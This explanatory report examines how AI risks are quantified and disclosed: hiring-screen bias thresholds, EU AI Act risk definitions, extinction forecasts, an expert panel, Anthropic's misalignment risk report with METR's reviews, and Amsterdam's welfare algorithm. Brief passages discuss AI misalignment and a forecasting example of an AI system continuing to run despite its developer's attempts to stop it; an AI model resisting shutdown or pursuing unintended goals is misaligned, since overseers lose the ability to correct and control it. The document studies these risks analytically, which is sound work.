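The original results described severity and probability separately. For accounting and auditing jobs, résumés with white names had an advantage of about 10% in the rankings of one model, GritLM. In a different result, white names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Neither figure shows how often to expect a gap of a given size.

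The reanalysis compares white men's and Black men's résumés in competition for GritLM's top 50 places. The average selection-rate ratio was 0.763. Wilson and colleagues counted how often the ratio fell below 0.8, and then repeated the count with a threshold of 0.666, which they based on a test of statistical significance:

| Threshold | Scenarios below it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
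| 0.8 | 55.41% | 54.11% to 56.70% |
| 0.666 | 20.72% | 19.67% to 21.75% |

The intervals are narrow because there were many scenarios. More data of the same kind would barely change either figure, but moving the threshold changes the result by almost 35 percentage points.

This is good evidence that publishing δ is not enough. Suppose a regulator decided, after a public debate, that a screen may fall below the fairness threshold in at most 30% of scenarios. GritLM would fail with a threshold of 0.8 and pass with 0.666, so whoever chose the threshold would have decided the outcome, perhaps without any debate.

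Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as epistemic uncertainty and combine the results into a single range for the chance of harm, 19.67% to 56.70%. Reporting the two figures separately would be clearer, because most of the range comes from using two definitions of harm, and combining them makes this look like doubt about a fact. Evidence could show what happens to applicants at each ratio, but not how large a gap an employer ought to tolerate.

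No real applicant lost a job in the experiment, so a low ratio is a hazard rather than a harm in Rismani and colleagues' terms. The ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, regardless of which group has the lower rate. The 55.41% can therefore include scenarios in which Black men's résumés did better, although the 2024 results suggest that most disparities disadvantaged Black men.

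The percentages also do not separate bias from chance. Suppose an employer fills 50 places from a very large pool, half white men and half Black men, by tossing a fair coin for each place. The split would be 22 to 28 or more uneven about 48% of the time, giving a ratio below 0.8, and 20 to 30 or more uneven about 20% of the time. Both figures are fairly close to GritLM's. Chance would produce fewer uneven splits if the pool were small, and it cannot explain the lowest ratio in the data, 0.042, which matches a split of 2 to 48. GritLM clearly favoured one group in some scenarios, but a reader would need a comparison with chance to judge how many.

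Some people would say that the coin-tossing employer's accidental split of 20 to 30 wrongs nobody, while others would say that the group with 20 places has lost out whatever the cause. The significance test suits the first view better, because it is designed to exclude gaps that chance could easily produce. Even so, the threshold it gives depends on the set-up. A split of 20 to 30 is significant by the usual standard if each group has 50 applicants. If the 50 places are filled from a very large pool, the split has to be at least as uneven as 18 to 32 to be significant, which would lower the threshold to 0.56.

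To communicate such results, Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card, which has not yet been tested. It lists the activity, its possible consequence, the severity, the chance variation, the strength of the analysts' knowledge and an overall risk level. The example card for GritLM rates the harm as moderate, the uncertainty as high and the overall risk as "very high". But the criteria in the paper's appendix give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. The higher rating may reflect the few extreme ratios, but the card gives no reason for it. Rating risk in words still involves a value judgement, and in this example the words make that judgement harder to check than numbers would.

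### Risk in the EU AI Act

A choice similar to setting a threshold in a research paper will soon have legal force and affect which rules companies have to follow. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. This is almost the same as the ISO/IEC definition, but the Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination.

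Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that fundamental rights can be included in calculations up to a point, though some legal scholars doubt this. The European Commission has said that it could not quantify effects on these rights, at least in money. But courts sometimes award money for violations of them. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Courts also rank harms whenever they decide that one right outweighs another. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that assessors can at least rank harms by severity, even if they cannot give each one a value.

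The Act does not specify how to combine severity with probability. The simplest method is to multiply them to get an expected loss, but Gasiola and colleagues think this does not fit the Act, which also takes account of a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical purposes. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with certain exceptions, regardless of how probable the harm is.

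They therefore propose weighing these benefits and burdens against the risk, and starting with severity. A regulator would first pick out the systems that could do serious harm, and estimate probabilities only for those. An invented example shows how the order can matter:

| System | Severity (points) | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 2 | 50% | 1 |

A regulator who uses expected loss treats A and B alike. One who first excludes anything with a severity below 100 will examine only A, while one who first excludes anything with a probability below 10% will examine only B.

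Starting with severity saves regulators from estimating probabilities for thousands of minor systems, and it fits the idea that some violations of rights are unacceptable even if they are rare. But a regulator may overlook slight harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health a little. Whether their method would catch this harm depends on whether the regulator judges the severity of one post or of a year's posts.

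### Choosing the event

The same choice can change a probability from almost zero to near certainty. Suppose a system causes one harm per million uses, and people use it ten million times a year. If each use is independent of the others, all three of these statements are correct:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular use causes harm | 0.0001% |
| One person's 100 uses in a year cause at least one harm | 0.01% |
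| The year's ten million uses cause at least one harm | 99.995% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000. On average there would be ten harms a year. A company that told a regulator the probability of harm is one in a million and a campaigner who replied that harm is practically certain could both be telling the truth.

Harms may also come in batches, for example if a faulty update affects everyone who uses the system that day. The same average of ten harms a year could come from a 1% chance each year of an update that causes 1,000 harms at once. There would then be a 99% chance of no harm in a given year, but the worst case would be much worse. A regulator therefore needs to know the number of uses and the pattern of harms as well as the rate.

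Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit such choices, a practice they call "risk hacking". The Act places heavier duties on riskier systems, yet it leaves much of the assessment to the companies that build and use them. Even if a system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, its provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by judging that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues base their warning on these incentives and do not document a company that has done this.

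A company that estimates the probability of harm only from observed cases, and has seen none, can report a probability of zero. This gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. A regulator could reverse this incentive by asking companies to report the highest rate of harm that is plausible given the data. After 100 uses without harm, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3%. After 1,000 it is about 0.3%, so a company would have to test more to report a lower risk.

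Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make risk hacking harder, because a company could no longer report only the event that makes the risk look lowest. But somebody would still have to decide which interpretations to require, and Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has not yet presented a specific method for calculating risk.

It has about a year before the main rules take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same Digital Omnibus that delayed Article 27, also postponed most of the other requirements for high-risk systems:

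| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of risk and the original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI for making child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

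High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Anyone carrying out an assessment under Article 27 will face the same questions about events and severity.

### Testing whether disclosure changes decisions

Researchers could test part of the dispute between critics and defenders. Critics expect people who see a risk number to overlook the choices behind it, while defenders expect them to notice those choices and argue about them.

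Researchers could give several hundred hiring managers or regulators an audit of the same screen. One group would read that the screen fell below the fairness threshold in 21% of scenarios and a second group would read 55%, with neither told of alternatives. A third group would see both figures and an explanation of the thresholds. All participants would decide whether to approve the screen, then list any choices the auditor made that might have changed the result.

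If the critics are right, the first two groups will make different decisions and few people in either will mention the threshold. If the defenders are right, many people will ask about it even when they see only one figure. The third group would show whether publishing alternatives changes people's decisions. The researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 50% to 35%.

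Participants in an experiment don't bear the consequences of their decisions, so a trial with real purchases would be more convincing. A regulator could choose half of the vendors at random, require them to publish results at several thresholds, and compare which products employers buy and which results applicants challenge. If the extra figures made little difference, the regulator would do better to set a single threshold itself, after consulting both applicants and employers.

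## Whether probabilities mean anything without a track record

Publishing the thresholds behind a risk number is of little use if the probability is a guess. An auditor can count how often a hiring screen passes too few women, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate a rate. People still assign probabilities to such events, and they disagree about whether the figures are meaningful enough to guide governments.

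### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Under the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 good applicants, a good applicant's probability of being rejected is 5%. This interpretation gives no figure for an event with no similar cases.

On the degree-of-belief interpretation, a probability measures how strongly somebody expects an event, so even a one-off event can have a probability. A person who puts the chance of a stock market crash this year at 10% should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the crash happens.

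A track record connects the two readings. If a forecaster's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, other people have a reason to rely on her next one. She can't build such a record on extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast or collect on the ticket.

### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that one-off events can have probabilities. They object that forecasts of AI-caused extinction lack the justification a government owes to people whose freedom it restricts, for example by limiting the open release of AI models.

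Insurers justify their estimates by pointing to past accidents, but no past event closely resembles AI-caused extinction. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, neither of which shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or control it. Scientists can also estimate some unprecedented risks from theory. They have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory links AI development to extinction.

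That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances of AI-caused extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
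| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Kaplan and Garrick thought that rational people with the same evidence must agree. But few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Months of shared arguments apparently did not remove these differences.

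Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI, so a good record on other questions may not show whom to trust. They also argue that scores cannot be used to tell whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the higher score.

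### What scores can detect

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments have to make judgements about the future anyway, and that percentages build a record others can score, whereas words such as "negligible" are hard to check. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, with no figure and no past cases behind the claim. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a defensible value judgement about which mistake is worse, but it does not make low estimates more reliable than high ones.

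Their hundred million is also much too high for a contest in which both forecasters answer the same questions. They assume different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. Suppose the shared questions are all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The better forecaster then gains about 0.0025 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After N questions, her average lead is 0.0025 × N, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √N. She has a 95% chance of being ahead once her average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 1,100 questions. If the questions covered events of every probability, only one in 100 would separate the two forecasters, so they would need about 110,000.

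A single forecaster's record can also reveal exaggeration. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and her figures are right, the probability that none of them happens is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

Scores can reveal when forecasters exaggerate rare risks, as long as the forecasters answer many questions about rare events. The objection about similarity still applies, because a good record on bank failures and factory explosions would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not that she understands AI.

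The tournament has begun to provide more relevant evidence. For *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models went on to achieve on three tests:

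| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

General progress in language models could raise all three scores, so the results were not independent and are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If they had been independent, the combination would be about 17 times as probable under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. The results still weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. But someone can foresee better AI and still misjudge how dangerous it is, and 38 questions are too few to test small probabilities. If 38 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 68% chance that none of them happened.

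### Harms with some data

The case against extinction forecasts rests on a lack of precedents, the rarity of the event and the long wait for an answer. More ordinary harms have these problems to a lesser degree:

| Harm | Similar past cases | When forecasters learn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring screen rejects a good applicant | Many | Within months, if the employer hires some rejected applicants as a test |
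| Criminals use AI in a ransom attack | Many attacks, but few records of what AI contributed | Within a year or so |
| AI causes human extinction | None | Never |

Suppose a vendor claims that its screening tool wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants. If an auditor follows 100 good applicants and finds 5 wrong rejections, that is strong evidence against the claim, because 5 or more would occur only 0.3% of the time if it were true. The argument against extinction forecasts barely applies to a probability that can be tested this way. It applies more strongly to cybercrime models such as SaferAI's, which start from past attack rates but rely on judgement to estimate the effect of AI.

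Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the question has a clear and meaningful answer. They cite a forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. The figure is less impressive because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

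### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities for 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

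For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments carried on as before, and once assuming cost-effective precautions. These were some of the average probabilities of catastrophe:

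| Risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing the risks.

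An average of 20% can result from every expert saying 20%, or from one in five saying 96% and the rest saying 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without precedents. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how wrong they might all be.

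The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own fields. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those figures were for disasters that would kill about 800 million people. The panel's definition of catastrophe included a financial loss in which nobody died, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

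In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. Here they use an average of disputed beliefs as if it were a measured failure rate, which is the mistake critics of extinction forecasts fear governments will make.

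By late 2030 people will be able to check whether any such catastrophe has happened, though they may dispute whether AI caused it. If the 18 risks were independent, the panel's figures would imply at most a 15% chance of no catastrophe (0.9¹⁸). If the catastrophes could only happen together, that chance could be as high as 78.5%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be substantial evidence against the panel's figures if the risks were independent, but weak evidence if they were closely linked. The researchers did not ask the experts how the risks were linked.

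### Why risk models are hard to validate

Breaking a risk into steps does not remove the need to check estimates against outcomes. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had no equivalent records for catastrophic AI risks. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are rarely documented. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident databases seldom record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it. The models are meant to help prevent disasters, so waiting for disasters to supply the data would defeat their purpose.

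The participants suggested partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the result depends on it. If tripling the assumed number of attackers leaves the ranking of safeguards unchanged, an error in that number matters little for choosing between them. Analysts can also list every assumption with its supporting evidence, then revise the model when an event, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, undermines one of them. Most participants preferred this to revising the model on a fixed timetable.

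A controlled trial can test one step of a model. Suppose an analyst assumes that AI raises novices' chance of breaking into a practice network from 10% to 30%. If only 12 of 100 novices with AI succeed, the analyst has good reason to lower the estimate. This seems the most valuable of the checks because it compares an assumption with what people do. A model's results can be stable when its inputs vary and still be wrong. Even a successful trial does not test the final probability of catastrophe.

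### Verbal judgements can be just as unstable

An assessor who gives up on numbers still has to judge how serious and how likely a harm is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists received written descriptions for every point on eight five-point scales and practised together for 90 minutes, but their ratings still differed widely. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and, by a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor.

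Some of the largest disagreements were about suicide and self-harm. Individual ratings of answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts differed from the group's average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm was the most disputed subject, but answers that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher figure, 0.602.

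Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards. One gave high marks for boundaries only if the AI system reminded the user that it was not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the more lenient one rated 4 out of 5 for boundaries.

The psychiatrists also hardly separated the severity of a possible harm from its likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91, so an assessor who combines severity and likelihood in a table may be counting one overall impression twice.

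The study shows that trained people can disagree badly about harm without estimating probabilities. It does not show that words are worse than numbers, because three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession and they used numbered scales. The scales at least made the disagreement measurable, whereas three written verdicts of "some concerns" could have hidden it.

### When a company calls a risk low

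AI companies often describe their most serious risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The company thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

One of the company's main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, four independent pieces of evidence of that strength would reduce the probability from even odds to about 2%. If all four relied on the same underlying evidence, the probability would stay near 20%. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which figure is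 closer to correct.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

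In a related case, reviewers had wider access but were still uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive confidential data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that others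 could clearly verify or falsify.

### Ranges, strength of evidence and robust decisions

METR's verdict on misalignment gives a best guess and a separate judgement of the evidence. Numerical estimates also need a separate judgement of the evidence, because an estimate of 1% could come from a study of 100,000 cases or from a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser that treats the soundness of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion as separate aspects of confidence.

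A range such as 0.1% to 10% conveys some of this doubt. Forecasters can build a track record by giving ranges for quantities, such as next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud. The true figure should fall inside their 90% ranges about nine times in ten. Nobody can check a range for the probability of a single event this way, because the event either happens or does not.

A wide range may still be enough for a decision. A precaution is worth its cost on average if the probability of harm is greater than

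cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a system failure would cost $1 billion, forecasters put its probability anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, and each of these precautions would halve it:

| Precaution | Cost | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident log | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| Outside testing | $1 million | 0.2% |
| More security staff | $5 million | 1% |
| One-year delay | $50 million | 10% |

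Every forecaster should support the log and the testing if they consider each on its own, and none should support the delay. Their disagreement affects only the decision about the security staff. This approach suits what the policy researcher Andy Stirling calls uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them. It requires agreement on how large the loss would be and how well the precautions work. It also fails if somebody treats extinction as an infinite loss, because any precaution then seems worthwhile at any probability above zero.

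Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The second condition seems too strict. It would rule out the $1 million test if preventing the failure were its only benefit, although every forecaster in the example thinks the test is worth the money. A government should examine the consequences of being wrong at both ends of the range.

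### A record that could settle part of the dispute

Forecasters with high and low estimates of AI risk could agree on a test in which both groups answer the same 1,000 or more questions about rare events in the next one to three years. One question might be whether an AI system will cause over $1 billion in damage without human direction. The organisers would set the rules for judging each answer beforehand and include a simple forecast based only on past rates for comparison.

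If none of 300 unrelated events rated at 1% happened, that would again suggest that the forecasters had exaggerated the risks, since there would be a 74% chance of this result if the true probabilities were 0.1%. If about three of the events happened, and the forecasters also beat the simple rival, critics would have to accept that people can estimate at least some rare AI harms. These figures assume that the events are unrelated, but AI incidents often share causes, so the organisers would need more questions.

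Collecting so many forecasts has become cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to unusual ones. Close contests remain hard to judge. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In three earlier contests, professionals led by 11 to 20 points, and the difference was statistically significant.

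A track record can inform estimates of extinction risk only if forecasters also state in advance what their long-term views imply about nearer events. Suppose people who expect disaster give a 60% chance that by 2029 an AI system will keep running for a month despite its developer's attempts to stop it, while sceptics give 5%. The odds would shift by a factor of 12 towards the worried group's view if this happened, and by a factor of about 2.4 towards the sceptics' view if it did not. Many such results could show which group understands AI better, but no record can test the last step, from losing control of an AI system to extinction.

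## What Amsterdam's welfare algorithm shows about metrics and consultation

People can check predictions about an ordinary public algorithm within months. Amsterdam did this in 2023 with Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. City staff expected it to be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. They measured its bias, consulted benefit recipients, and heard from an adviser who doubted that anyone should build such a system, so the case involved all three families of methods.

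### The plan

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigation may delay payment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

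The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial selection. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. One internal document projected that the system would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess, so officials saw early checks as a way to protect them.

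Officials also knew what could go wrong. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

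Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Staff had labelled more than half of the past cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Every later count of "wrong" flags depends on the same kind of human judgement.

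### What the Participation Council asked for

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of people the system would affect. City staff presented the plan to them in autumn 2021 and met them twice more.

In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, an account on the city's research website, Open Research Amsterdam, gives three reasons:

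- Treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

Staff removed age and some other variables that could introduce bias. They also took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but they continued the project. Editing the model could address only one of the three objections, the one about year of birth.

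The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, or 30 in every 1,000. Caseworkers would flag about 70 of those 1,000 applications, more than 35 of them wrongly. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of the 970 honest applications would make about 49 such errors. To improve on the caseworkers, it would have to wrongly flag less than about 4% of honest applications.

The 3% figure somewhat understates what the city hoped to gain, because Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes before they turned into debts. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not use this argument to answer the council. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to support the idea. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

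### Choosing a metric and correcting the model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as it was to wrongly flag people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

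Lighthouse Reports give four measures of this model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

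That is a reasonable aim, but the measure doesn't account for how many applicants in each group were blameless. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, which leaves 53% and 40% blameless. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have called it fair, even though a blameless Dutch applicant would have had about a 28% chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant about 37%.

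To correct the model, the analysts reweighted its training data. Suppose the past cases include 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. The analysts can count each of those 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western people as 1.25 cases. In the Western group, they can count each of the 40 people worth investigating as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Each group then has a weighted total of about 50 people worth investigating, which makes the model less likely to treat anything associated with nationality as a warning sign.

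In tests, the method nearly equalized the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

Lighthouse Reports call such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That is true of the conflict between fairness criteria, but it was not mathematically inevitable that parents would be worse off. The city missed that they were because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis, as its spokesperson later confirmed.

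### Judging people by past cases

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been informally advising the city on its algorithms for almost two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. He wrote to officials that reweighting might help migrants as a group but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Nobody has shown whether he was right about these subgroups, because the figures Lighthouse Reports obtained cover only one characteristic at a time. But the result for parents supports his general point that correcting one gap can leave or widen another.

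His deeper objection was to the system's purpose. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which he thinks nobody can predict. This objection only partly applies to Smart Check, because the model estimated whether a submitted application contained errors, not what the applicant would do later. But the estimate depended partly on how other people with similar assets or housing histories had behaved, and no bias test can establish whether that is acceptable.

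Caseworkers also rely on experience with earlier applicants, so the objection, taken strictly, applies to them too. The city could avoid such judgements by choosing applications at random. If 3% are fraudulent, 70 random checks would find about 2 fraudulent applications, whereas the caseworkers' 70 flags may lead to about 30 findings of some kind. A city could still make the political choice to accept this loss for the sake of equal treatment, or to check everybody, as Amsterdam did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home.

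Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, wanted politicians to make that choice. Officials told the council about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month they had set for the pilot to begin. IJmker thought the many protocols had obscured questions such as when profiling is justified, which "you cannot put into a checkbox". De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

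Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, a chapter on Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, that this kind of scrutiny of the algorithm's categories and their place in Dutch welfare history could have exposed its bias against migrant mothers before anyone used it. In Amsterdam, the same reasoning would have been consistent with the first model's bias against non-Western applicants and the wrongful flagging of parents, but it would not have led anyone to expect what happened next.

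### The live pilot

The pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The reweighted model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

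The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. It was trained on a group in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports think the city could easily have raised the threshold. They found the reversal of the nationality gap harder to explain.

The comparison with caseworkers is less secure because accounts of their role differ. The joint investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account has the model fully replacing the caseworkers' selection. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national list of government algorithms, describes staff checking whatever the model had flagged. If nobody screened the same applications independently, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from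 an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

Goelzer's account for the city also describes the results more positively than the journalists do. It reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists are more convincing on performance because Lighthouse Reports published their data, while the city's account gives no figures.

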